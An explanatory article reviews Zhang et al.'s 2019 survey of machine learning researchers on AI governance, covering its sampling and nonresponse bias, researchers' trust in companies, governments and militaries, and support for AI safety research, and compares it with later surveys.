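# The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers on AI ethics and governance (Zhang et al., 2021)

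## How the survey was made and who answered it

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) is a survey of researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. It covers their opinions on how society should handle AI: which problems need managing, which companies and governments deserve trust, how much safety research the field should do, how openly it should publish, and what researchers should refuse to build for armies. The paper appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in August 2021, but the researchers answered the survey in the autumn of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The six authors were Baobao Zhang, of the government department at Cornell University; Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler and Allan Dafoe, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford; and Lauren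 Kahn and Michael Horowitz, of Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

Zhang et al. had a practical reason to survey machine learning researchers. People close to a technology are well placed to spot new risks and work on technical fixes. Because employers compete for them, they can also choose an organisation whose values they share, or challenge one when they disagree with its values. For example, in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work for the Pentagon.

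The survey draws on the political science idea of an "epistemic community", which is a network of experts whose shared understanding of a problem shapes policy. Zhang and colleagues cite two precedents, the specialists who helped form norms on nuclear weapons and the scientists who did the same for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. AI researchers may not have comparable influence. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) began their own survey at University College London (UCL) from a similar assumption, but concede that private capital and national security may matter more.

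### The sample

The 2019 survey used the sampling method of an earlier survey that Zhang and Dafoe had helped run. In May and June 2016, that survey questioned researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. For the 2019 survey, the team emailed researchers with papers at the 2018 meetings of the same conferences, and added the people who had answered in 2016. They contacted 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. The median respondent took 17.4 minutes. The team offered a $250 gift card to one in ten respondents, chosen by lottery.

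The same questionnaire included questions about future AI progress and about where researchers would consider moving for work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports the forecasts, and *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn et al., 2021) reports the answers about moving.

A companion paper by Zwetsloot and colleagues gives the respondents' countries of residence, which the main paper leaves out. It places 209 in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom, 25 in France and only 21 in China, with 72 unknown. A little under half of those with a known location lived in the United States.

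The forecasting paper counts the responses differently. It reports 524 responses from 2,652 authors at the 2018 conferences, a rate of 20%, and another 84 from the 352 people carried over from 2016. That would make 608 responses from 3,004 people, whereas the governance paper reports 524 from 3,030, including the carried-over group. The two accounts are inconsistent as written, but the true response rate is probably between 17% and 20%, which is close enough for most purposes. In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues also report that a technical error left out some questions for part of the sample. They sent a corrected version, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. The governance paper's methods section gives only the autumn dates.

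The sample was drawn from NeurIPS and ICML authors, and Zhang et al. note that it may lean towards machine learning over other kinds of AI, towards theory over applications, and away from industry researchers who work on products and publish less. A later survey, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, offers some reassurance because it went to authors at six venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the results, found that respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample on the questions that were checked. All six venues are academic, though, so this is weak evidence about the views of industry researchers who work on products.

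### How many people stand behind each number

Almost every result in the paper rests on fewer than 524 answers, because some people stopped early and the team showed each respondent only a random part of the longer lists. A respondent saw five of 13 AI problems, five of about 20 organisations, two of three military uses, and three of seven parts of a research project that a researcher might share. This let the survey cover many topics in 17 minutes but made the results less precise. Each AI problem received between 147 and 179 ratings. Each organisation received between 56 and 134, with the fewest for the US military as rated by people who do research in the United States. The team asked 284 people how much priority AI safety research should get.

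The margin of error matters with samples of this size. The average answer from 100 people will differ from the average for the whole group they come from, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. It equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation (the spread of the answers) and n is the number of people. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. If someone repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true average.

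Google, for example, got an average trust rating of 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 3. That rating comes from 131 people and has a standard error of 0.07, which gives an interval from 1.21 to 1.49. DeepMind, Google's sister AI laboratory, got 1.37 from 99 people, with an interval from 1.19 to 1.55. This evidence isn't enough to rank the two. For a percentage, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share written as a fraction and n is the number of people. With 284 people and a share near one half, the interval extends about six percentage points in each direction.

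Estimates for subgroups are much less reliable. The paper compares respondents who took their first degree in China with those who took it in the United States, but only nine of the China-educated respondents rated DeepMind. The regressions use the Holm correction, which reduces the risk of chance findings by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

Where a respondent answered "I don't know" or skipped an item, Zhang and colleagues filled in the overall average. This leaves the average unchanged but understates how much the answers vary, so the confidence intervals are slightly too narrow. On lethal autonomous weapons, where 14 of 306 answers were filled in, it shrinks the standard error by about 5%, too little to change any conclusions.

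### The people who did not answer

The intervals reflect only random sampling error, not nonresponse bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey think differently from those who don't. Nonresponse bias is the larger danger here because more than four in five of the people invited did not answer.

To check for non-response bias, Zhang and colleagues took a random sample of 446 non-respondents and collected public information about them online. Respondents tended to be more junior, with a mean h-index of 14.4, compared with 19.7 for non-respondents. (A researcher with an h-index of 15 has 15 papers each cited at least 15 times.) About 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of non-respondents, and 33% were current PhD students, compared with 20%. The share of men was nearly the same (91% and 89%), and there was no significant difference in where people worked or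 had studied. In a regression that controlled for these traits, a lower h-index and an academic job were still associated with responding, but being a student no longer was.

The survey over-represents junior academics. Zhang et al. conclude that they "do not see evidence of concerning levels of response bias", which is fair for the traits they measured. Even if academics and everyone else differed by a whole point on some scale, a very large gap, having 12 percentage points too many academics would shift the average by only 0.12 points.

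But the comparison between respondents and non-respondents covered their careers, not their opinions. Two researchers may have the same h-index, kind of job and degree, yet one opens an email about AI governance because the subject bothers them and the other deletes it. The bias in an average equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the gap in opinion between the two groups. If 60% of respondents support a policy and only 50% of non-respondents do, then at a 17% response rate the true figure is about 52%. The survey would overstate support by eight points, which is more than the sampling interval allows for on most of its questions. There is no evidence of such a gap, but the comparison used data from home pages and could not have detected one.

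Grace and colleagues were more careful about this problem in 2016, keeping the survey's content and goals out of the invitation to give people with strong views less reason to opt in. They wrote that they still could not rule out bias from traits they had not measured. Zhang and colleagues do not describe their invitation's wording in their methods description.

Zhang et al. also wrongly claim a higher response rate than the other surveys of AI researchers they reviewed. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose method they copied, 352 of 1,634 people answered. That is 21%, higher than both the 17% Zhang et al. report and the 20% in the forecasting paper. The 2019 survey did have more respondents than the 2016 one (524 against 352). Its claim to wider global coverage is doubtful, since Grace and colleagues counted respondents from 43 countries and Zwetsloot and colleagues counted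 27, though one figure may refer to origin and the other to residence. A survey described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) had a completion rate of 40.4%, but this is not a fair comparison because its organisers approached people at conferences and counted only those who had already agreed to take part.

The 17% response rate is high compared with those of later surveys. The invitation for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also didn't disclose the topic, and 6.2% of the AI researchers who received it in May 2024 ended up in the sample. The UCL survey of the same summer, which offered no payment, had a rate of 7.6%.

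### Openness and funding

Zhang et al. preregistered their analysis on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Preregistration makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the flattering one, but it does not affect who answers the survey. They have not released individual responses because they promised respondents privacy and told ethics boards in their applications that they would not share them. They also argue that the population is small enough for someone to recognise individuals in the data. The appendix instead gives the question wording and detailed tables by workplace and place of study. Outsiders can use these to check much of the arithmetic, but not to reweight the sample to correct for its many junior academics.

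Funding came from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Open Philanthropy, the CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars Program and the Minerva Research Initiative, the US Defense Department's program for funding social science. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave further support. The Defense Department therefore helped pay for a survey that included a question about trust in the US military. Zhang et al. declare no competing interests, and the answers show low trust in militaries and strong opposition to autonomous weapons, results that such a sponsor is unlikely to have wanted. The question about safety research deserves the same suspicion, because Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley initiative both support work on risks from advanced AI, but its wording is available for readers to judge.

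### The surveys used for comparison

Zhang et al. compared the researchers' answers with those from a 2018 public survey, in which Zhang and Dafoe put similar questions to 2,000 US adults through the polling firm YouGov. The comparison is rough because the researchers were an international group and the public sample was only American, so some differences between experts and the public may be differences between countries.

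Later surveys of researchers fall into two kinds, partly reflecting a disagreement about what to ask. The 2023 Expert Survey reused most of its questions from 2016 and 2022 and asked mainly for predictions. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and prevents them from describing the risks in other terms. Their own questionnaire, first reported in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), included an open question about what worried people most.

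The 2019 forecasts provide evidence for part of this objection. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents asked to name a year for a given probability expected human-level AI much sooner than those asked to name a probability for a given year, although the two questions are logically equivalent. The objection applies less to the governance questions, since researchers know best whom they themselves trust. But these questions share a weakness with the forecasting surveys, because respondents could rate only the problems that Zhang and colleagues had listed.

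In 2025, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared the attitudes of 1,013 AI experts with those of the public, an approach similar to UCL's.

| Survey | Date | Population | Size | Design and response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 researcher survey, Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2015 | 352 | Email with a financial reward; 21% |
| 2018 public survey, Zhang and Dafoe | 2018 | US adults | 2,000 | YouGov sample, weighted to match the population |
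| 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2018, plus 2016 respondents | 524 | Email with a lottery; 17% |
| 2023 Expert Survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | October 2023 | Recent authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | Preregistered; mostly repeated questions |
| UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints, 2020–24 | 4,260 analysed | Email without payment; 7.6% started it |
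| Pew Research Center | Published April 2025 | AI experts | 1,013 | Compared with public attitudes |

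## Which AI problems matter and who is trusted to handle them

Zhang and colleagues gave respondents a list of AI problems and asked how important it was for tech companies and governments to "carefully manage" each one over the next ten years. Respondents answered on a slider from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The full list had the same 13 problems that Zhang and Dafoe put to the US public in 2018 for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

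| Problem | Researchers | US public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 | +0.06 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 | +0.02 |
| Critical system failure (a long regional power cut, a market crash) | 2.57 | 2.47 | +0.10 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 | −0.07 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 | −0.03 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 | −0.06 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 | −0.11 |
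| Accuracy of medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 | −0.07 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 | −0.19 |
| Value alignment (safe, trustworthy systems that share human values) | 2.35 | 2.55 | −0.20 |
| Unemployment from automation | 2.27 | 2.50 | −0.23 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 | −0.36 |
| US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 | −0.75 |

Ten of the 13 problems scored between 2.35 and 2.59 among researchers, and the order near the top means little. Criminal justice bias scored 0.06 higher than surveillance, in fifth place, but the standard error of that difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. When Zhang and colleagues used a regression to compare each problem with one of the top-scoring problems, only four scored reliably lower: value alignment, unemployment, hiring bias and US-China competition. The result for value alignment is puzzling because most respondents wanted more safety research.

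The question's format encourages high scores because respondents rated each problem separately, and most items named a goal that few people would call unimportant, such as ensuring that autonomous vehicles are safe. Respondents did not have to say which problem should come first if money or attention were limited.

Zhang and colleagues write that researchers cared slightly more than the public about critical system failure, criminal justice bias and autonomous vehicles, but each of these gaps is smaller than two standard errors and may be noise. There is stronger evidence that the public put more weight than researchers on hiring bias, unemployment, value alignment and cyber attacks. Zhang and colleagues omit cyber attacks from their list of such issues, although that gap is more than three standard errors.

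### The low score for US-China competition

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the survey's wording may explain why US-China competition came last. Researchers might believe that the risks are real but doubt that "tech companies and governments" can reduce them by managing them carefully. This is plausible, but wording alone doesn't explain why the public gave the issue a higher score, 2.52, on a similar question. Either researchers read the item more literally than the public did, or they worry less about the issue.

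Nationality explains only part of the gap. Researchers who took their first degree in Europe rated the problem 1.59 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who took it in the United States and 2.26 for those who took it in China. The China figure comes from 17 people, and its difference from the US figure is not statistically significant. The US-educated researchers still rated the problem 0.62 lower than the US public did.

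Some later evidence suggests that researchers really are indifferent to geopolitics. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about researchers' greatest worry, only 0.2% of the 3,718 answers concerned geopolitics. The 2019 wording can't explain this result, because the later question did not include anything about who should manage the problem. But a person may think a problem fairly important without ranking it first, so both results are compatible with a middling level of concern.

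Scores for surveillance also varied by where researchers were educated. Those educated in Europe gave it 2.81, the highest score any of these groups gave to any problem, while those educated in China gave it 2.10. Men scored all problems about 0.28 lower than other respondents did, after controls for education, workplace and the problem being scored.

Researchers' relatively low concern about job losses has persisted. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports that 25% of AI experts were extremely or very concerned about job losses in the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, compared with 56% of US adults. In both groups, 55% were that concerned about biased decisions.

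### The trust question

To measure trust, Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that each organization on a list could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted it to do so "in the best interests of the public." Respondents could answer "no trust at all" (0), "not too much trust" (1), "a fair amount of trust" (2) or "a great deal of trust" (3).

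The question assumes that every organisation has the power to shape AI, so it measures belief in their good intentions, not their competence. Zhang and colleagues say this was deliberate. A respondent could give the United Nations a 3 and still expect it to have no influence.

| Organisation | Researchers' trust score | Standard error | Ratings | US public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 0.06 | 104 | 1.35 |
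| Intergovernmental research body like CERN | 2.08 | 0.06 | 114 | 1.30 |
| European Union (EU) | 1.98 | 0.06 | 114 | – |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 0.06 | 103 | 1.35 |
| United Nations (UN) | 1.74 | 0.08 | 122 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 0.08 | 113 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 0.07 | 118 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | 0.09 | 99 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 0.07 | 131 | 1.20 |
| Own government (researchers outside the US) | 1.33 | 0.08 | 100 | – |
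| Apple | 1.05 | 0.07 | 117 | 1.19 |
| US government | 0.94 | 0.07 | 113 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.06 | 108 | 1.22 |
| Own military (researchers outside the US) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 106 | – |
| US military (researchers in the US) | 0.73 | 0.10 | 56 | 1.56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.06 | 116 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.06 | 104 | 0.78 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.05 | 131 | – |
| Baidu | 0.50 | 0.05 | 134 | – |
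| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.06 | 115 | – |
| Chinese military (researchers in the US) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 60 | – |

The most trusted organisations were those least involved in building AI, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Their example of a scientific organisation was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's own professional society. An AI equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was only an idea, so it had no record that could reduce trust in it. The Partnership on AI is a consortium of tech companies, academics and civil society groups.

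The evidence that researchers trust the EU more than the UN is decent but not overwhelming. The EU scored 1.98 and the UN 1.74, a difference of 0.24. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10, so the difference is 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues get a p-value of 0.010 from their regression, which allows for the fact that some people rated both. However, the table's 21 organisations form 210 pairs, and about two of those would reach p = 0.010 by chance even if researchers trusted every organisation equally.

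Most of the gap between the EU and the UN comes from researchers educated in Asia, who gave the EU 2.15 (34 respondents) and the UN 1.58 (42 respondents). European loyalty doesn't explain it, since researchers educated in Europe put the EU only 0.15 above the UN. Those educated in North America gave both 1.68. It is also unclear what respondents were rating, because they saw only the name "EU", which Zhang and colleagues meant to cover the EU's government, universities and other institutions within its borders, or both.

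### How much do researchers trust companies?

The paper's abstract reports "moderate trust in most Western tech companies", but this trust is moderate only in comparison with trust in Facebook and the Chinese companies. No company reached 2, the score for "a fair amount of trust". OpenAI came closest at 1.50, with a 95% interval that extends up to 1.66. Apple's score was almost exactly that for "not too much trust", and Amazon and Facebook scored lower.

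Zhang and colleagues also report a pooled trust score for tech companies, 0.98 from researchers and 1.33 from the American public. More than half of this gap comes from researchers' ratings of three Chinese companies, so it would be a mistake to conclude that researchers trust the industry much less than the public does. The researchers' score averages 1,171 ratings of ten companies, and 381 of those ratings were for Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. Without these three companies, the researchers' mean rises to about 1.18.

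What remains is still not a like-for-like comparison, because the public's 1.33 is a rating of "tech companies" in general and not an average over named ones. Both groups did rate Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon by name. A simple average over those five gives 1.06 for researchers and 1.13 for the public, which is hardly a difference. (The public's company scores may themselves be off by about 0.1. The appendix gives Facebook 0.85 and 0.91 on two versions of the question but 0.78 for the two combined.)

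Researchers' trust scores varied more across the five companies, from 0.58 to 1.43, than the public's, which ranged from 0.78 to 1.26. Researchers trusted Google and Microsoft somewhat more than the public did, and Amazon considerably less. They may know more about the companies, or they may think better of those that publish research and hire people like them. The survey has no question that would distinguish between these explanations.

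### The military and the United Nations

Researchers and the public disagree most about the US military. Researchers working in the United States gave it a trust score of 0.73, while the US public gave it 1.56, the joint highest score in the public survey. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's report on that survey, 49% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military, and 50% had that much confidence in university researchers.

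The public and the researchers answered different questions. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public how much confidence they had in the military to *develop* AI in the public's best interest. The 2019 question was about trust, covered use as well as development, and specified "advanced" AI. A person might trust the army to build a good navigation system but not want it to direct the technology as a whole.

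The public survey allows a rough check on the effect of wording because it included two questions about several organisations, one on developing AI and one on managing its development and use. Scores averaged about 0.1 higher on the first. Even a wording effect several times that size would not account for the whole difference of 0.83 (standard error about 0.11). Some of the rest may reflect nationality, as many researchers in the United States come from abroad. But the 17 US-educated researchers who rated the US military gave it an average of only 0.92.

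Although they distrusted the US military, researchers working in the United States trusted the US government about as much as the public did, giving it 1.11 compared with the public's 1.05. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the public's view of the military is the unusual one, because Americans trust their military highly on almost everything. In a poll they cite, 83% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public interest.

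Researchers trust the UN more than the American public does, rating it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06. The international makeup of the researcher sample does not appear to explain the gap, since researchers working in the United States gave the UN 1.77.

### Chinese and Western companies

Trust in companies depended on where researchers took their first degree. Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to 440 ratings from 159 people educated in the United States or China. It has four terms:

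trust = 0.457 + 0.707 × W + 0.831 × C − 0.437 × (W × C)

W is 1 for a Western company and 0 for a Chinese one, and C is 1 for a respondent educated in China and 0 for one educated in the United States. US-educated researchers gave Chinese companies a trust score of 0.46 and Western ones 0.457 + 0.707 = 1.16. China-educated researchers gave Chinese companies 0.457 + 0.831 = 1.29 and Western ones 1.56. The preference for Western companies was therefore 0.71 among US-educated researchers and 0.27 among China-educated ones.

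Both groups preferred Western companies, and the China-educated group trusted both kinds of company more than the other group did. The last term in the equation measures how far the two preferences differ. Its standard error is 0.154, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.14 to 0.74, which makes the direction fairly secure but leaves the size uncertain.

Results for individual companies are even less reliable, because between 22 and 32 US-educated researchers and between 9 and 21 China-educated researchers rated each one. In the China-educated group, Tencent's rating of 1.59 is based on 17 people and Baidu's 1.00 on 19.

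China-educated and US-educated researchers differed most on the Chinese government, which 14 China-educated researchers rated 1.30 and 27 US-educated ones rated 0.14. The two groups were close on the UN and on the US government, which the China-educated group rated 1.00 and the US-educated group 1.08, so the China-educated group did not give higher ratings across the board. Its ratings do not represent the views of researchers in China, since only 21 respondents were known to live there and many of the China-educated group were probably working abroad.

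### Trust since 2019

Nobody appears to have asked machine learning researchers the 2019 trust question again, so there is no trend data for these scores. Later surveys have asked related questions, mostly about companies or governments in general.

In the closest survey, by Pew, McClain and colleagues found that 55% of the AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 53% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. The difference is within the margin of error of about three points. Only 16% had "quite a bit" or "a great deal" of confidence in companies, and 13% in government. Even so, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, while 28% worried more that it would go too far.

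Among the experts Pew surveyed, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business. The 2019 survey does not show this pattern. Its industry researchers were, if anything, less trusting than its academics, giving the seven Western companies an average rating of about 1.09, compared with about 1.22 from academics, weighted by the number of ratings. The two groups' opinions may have diverged as AI became a large business. But Pew surveyed only people living in the United States and recruited from policy and business conferences as well as technical ones, which could also explain the split.

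Academics' distrust of companies extends to the research agenda. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, whose sample was about three-quarters university and research staff, a majority agreed that the technology industry "plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". But only about 4% named the concentration of power as their greatest worry, and 2% named the big tech companies.

The hypothetical situation in the 2019 question has since come closer to reality. In a 2026 survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, almost 70% expected the leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. Regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, was among the experts' top concerns.

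The recent evidence on trust in governments and international bodies comes from surveys of the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a Pew survey from spring 2025 in which a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Researchers ranked the three in the same order in 2019. The US figures show how much wording matters. In the Pew survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI "effectively", while in an Ipsos poll from the same spring only 31% trusted it to do so "responsibly". The Next Web (2026) reports a newer Pew survey in which 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government on AI, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies stayed at 59%.

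Ratings of named companies exist, but not from a sample of researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports outside reviewers' grades for companies' safety practices. It places Meta, Facebook's parent company, fourth, and gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades don't measure trust, and the panel is too small to represent researchers as a whole. SciPinion's *Which AI Models Do Experts Use and Trust?* covers which companies experts trust, but it is an open poll of experts across many fields.

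OpenAI's score is the most out of date, because the organisation has changed its legal form. It began as a nonprofit, and in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey the public gave "non-profit (e.g., OpenAI)" 1.44 on the "develop" version of the question. In March 2019 it announced a move to a "capped-profit" structure, a hybrid of nonprofit and business, so the researchers who gave it 1.50 that autumn were rating a different kind of organisation. It has since converted to a for-profit company. Elon Musk, one of its founders, challenged the conversion in court, but the case ended on a procedural point in May 2026 and left it in place, according to Echo Group, which polled 137 Americans during the trial.

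A survey repeating the question now would also need a new list of companies. DeepMind has merged with Google's other main AI laboratory, and Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not exist in 2019.

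## AI safety research, review before publication and open sharing

About two-thirds of respondents wanted AI safety research to get more priority, although value alignment ranked only tenth among the 13 AI problems. Zhang and colleagues first told respondents that the term meant work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Their three examples were making algorithms interpretable to humans, making systems robust to adversarial inputs (data designed to cause errors) and to data unlike those they learned from, and making sure that a system's behaviour matches its operator's true intentions. They then asked how much priority the tech industry, academia, governments and others should give this research "relative to today".

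Of the 284 people asked how much AI safety research should be prioritized, 193 (68%) wanted it prioritized more, including 84 who answered "much more". Another 68 (24%) answered "about the same", 15 (5%) wanted less or much less, and eight did not know. The standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 284) = 0.028, so the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues call this "an overwhelming majority", which is a bit strong for two-thirds, but sampling error alone could not account for the majority.

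Support for more safety research extended beyond safety researchers. Only 42 respondents rated themselves "very familiar" with the field, a rating meant for people who had worked in it. Even if all 42 wanted more safety research, so did 151 of the other 242 (62%). Familiarity was only weakly associated with the answer, and the association was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gender made more difference, with men scoring 0.48 lower than women and others after controls, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more").

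A more serious weakness is that respondents could ask for more safety research without saying what the field should do less of. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the AAAI, the field's professional society, that did pose a choice. In that survey, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities. The choice was between goals, not budgets, but the result suggests that the preference for caution holds when respondents have to weigh it against another goal.

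### Has support grown since 2016?

Zhang and colleagues report "significant growth" in support since the 2016 researcher survey, but acknowledge that a change of definition may be responsible. The 2016 figure is 49% in the journal version, 47% in their preprint and 48% in the original paper by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts, the research group behind the Expert Survey series that began with the 2016 survey, gives a breakdown in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that supports 49%, with 35% answering "more" and 14% "much more".

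Whichever figure is right, the rise to 68% is too large to be due to chance. Even if only 100 people had answered the question in 2016, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.028² + 0.050²), or about 0.057, and the 19-point rise would be more than three times that. The definition is a bigger problem for the comparison than sampling error.

| | 2016 wording | 2019 wording |
|---|---|---|
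| Purpose of the research | Mainly to minimise the potential risks of AI | To make AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions |
| Work aimed mainly at capabilities | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Examples | Interpretability for the sake of safety; long-term existential risks; formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification); policy research on public benefits | Interpretability; robustness to unfamiliar or adversarial inputs; alignment with the operator's true intentions |
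| Who should set the priority | Society | The tech industry, academia and governments, for instance |

The 2019 wording is easier to support than the 2016 wording, which excluded research aimed mainly at better performance and included existential risk in its list. A researcher who dismisses the risk of human extinction can still want image classifiers that resist adversarial inputs, and work on most of the 2019 examples would also improve AI products.

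In 2022, AI Impacts returned to the 2016 wording and again surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 Expert Survey also used the 2016 wording, with a wider sample.

| Survey | Wording | Much less | Less | About the same | More | Much more | Total wanting more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 5% | 8% | 38% | 35% | 14% | 49% |
| 2019 | 2019 | 1% | 4% | 24% | 38% | 30% | 68% |
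| 2022 | 2016 | 2% | 9% | 20% | 35% | 33% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2016, with an extra example for some | – | – | – | – | – | 70% |

Support therefore rose between 2016 and 2022, measured with the same wording in the same kind of sample. How much of the rise had happened by 2019 is less clear, because that year's survey used a different definition. The share wanting less safety research fell from 13% in 2016 to 5% in 2019, then rose to 11% in 2022, when the old wording returned. This pattern would fit with respondents finding less to object to in the 2019 definition, so the 68% recorded that year may be somewhat higher than the old wording would have produced.

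The 2023 survey provides some evidence on the other side. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that some respondents saw an additional example of safety research, measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers did not differ detectably from the others' (p = 0.56), so the surveyors combined the two groups, 1,329 people in all. But this change was much smaller than the one in 2019, since the wording still excluded capabilities work and included the example about existential risk.

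Comparing the same people's answers over time would help settle the matter. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey for this purpose, but its summary of the results doesn't include the comparison. AI Impacts also warns that much of the 2019 data is "not directly comparable" with its own.

Each survey asked whether researchers wanted more or less safety research than the current level, so the similar shares who wanted more in 2019 (68%) and 2023 (70%) don't show that researchers wanted the same amount in both years. The field was probably doing more safety research in 2023 than in 2019. If so, the 70% wanted a higher level than the 68% did in 2019.

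The next survey results, from a 2024 wave, are overdue. Katja Grace, who helped run the Expert Surveys, wrote in July 2025 that they "should be out soon", replying to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* The AI Impacts blog had not published them by January 2026.

### Why value alignment ranked tenth

The two results are compatible. People want more of something when they think it gets less effort than it deserves, whereas an importance rating is closer to a judgment of how much effort it deserves. A researcher who thinks that value alignment deserves 2% of the field's effort and currently gets 1% should answer "more" to the safety question, but can still think that nine other problems matter more.

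The rank also makes the score sound worse than it is, since value alignment was only 0.24 points below the top problem.

The two questions also differ in subject. The importance question was about management by companies and governments, and its value alignment item mentioned "human values". The safety question was about research and mentioned the operator's intentions. A respondent might consider value alignment too vague or too distant for a government to manage, but regard safety research as good engineering.

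Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 Expert Surveys were similarly split over a specific version of the alignment problem, presented through an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that if a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective penalises this. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

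In 2022, 58% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, and 40% thought it less valuable. In 2023, 54% gave it one of these two importance ratings, and respondents again did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems. In both years, 57% thought it harder than other problems. Perhaps some doubted that work on it would be useful yet, but respondents were not asked for their reasons.

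### Existential risk and other worries

In the 2024 UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) all came up more often. These results may seem to undercut the demand for safety research, and O'Donovan and colleagues present them as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

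The UCL results are a fair corrective to the idea that most AI researchers worry chiefly about extinction. They are compatible with the 68% in the 2019 survey, whose definition of AI safety research covered interpretability and robustness and did not mention extinction. Some of the UCL answers concerned similar problems, with 3.8% about "black box" models, whose reasoning people cannot inspect, and another 4.0% about errors and other limits on performance. Someone whose greatest worry is misinformation may also want more safety research.

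The open question also records only the first worry that comes to mind. In the 2023 Expert Survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI. A person can hold that view and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as their greatest worry. The open question does, however, avoid the framing that O'Donovan and colleagues criticise in such surveys.

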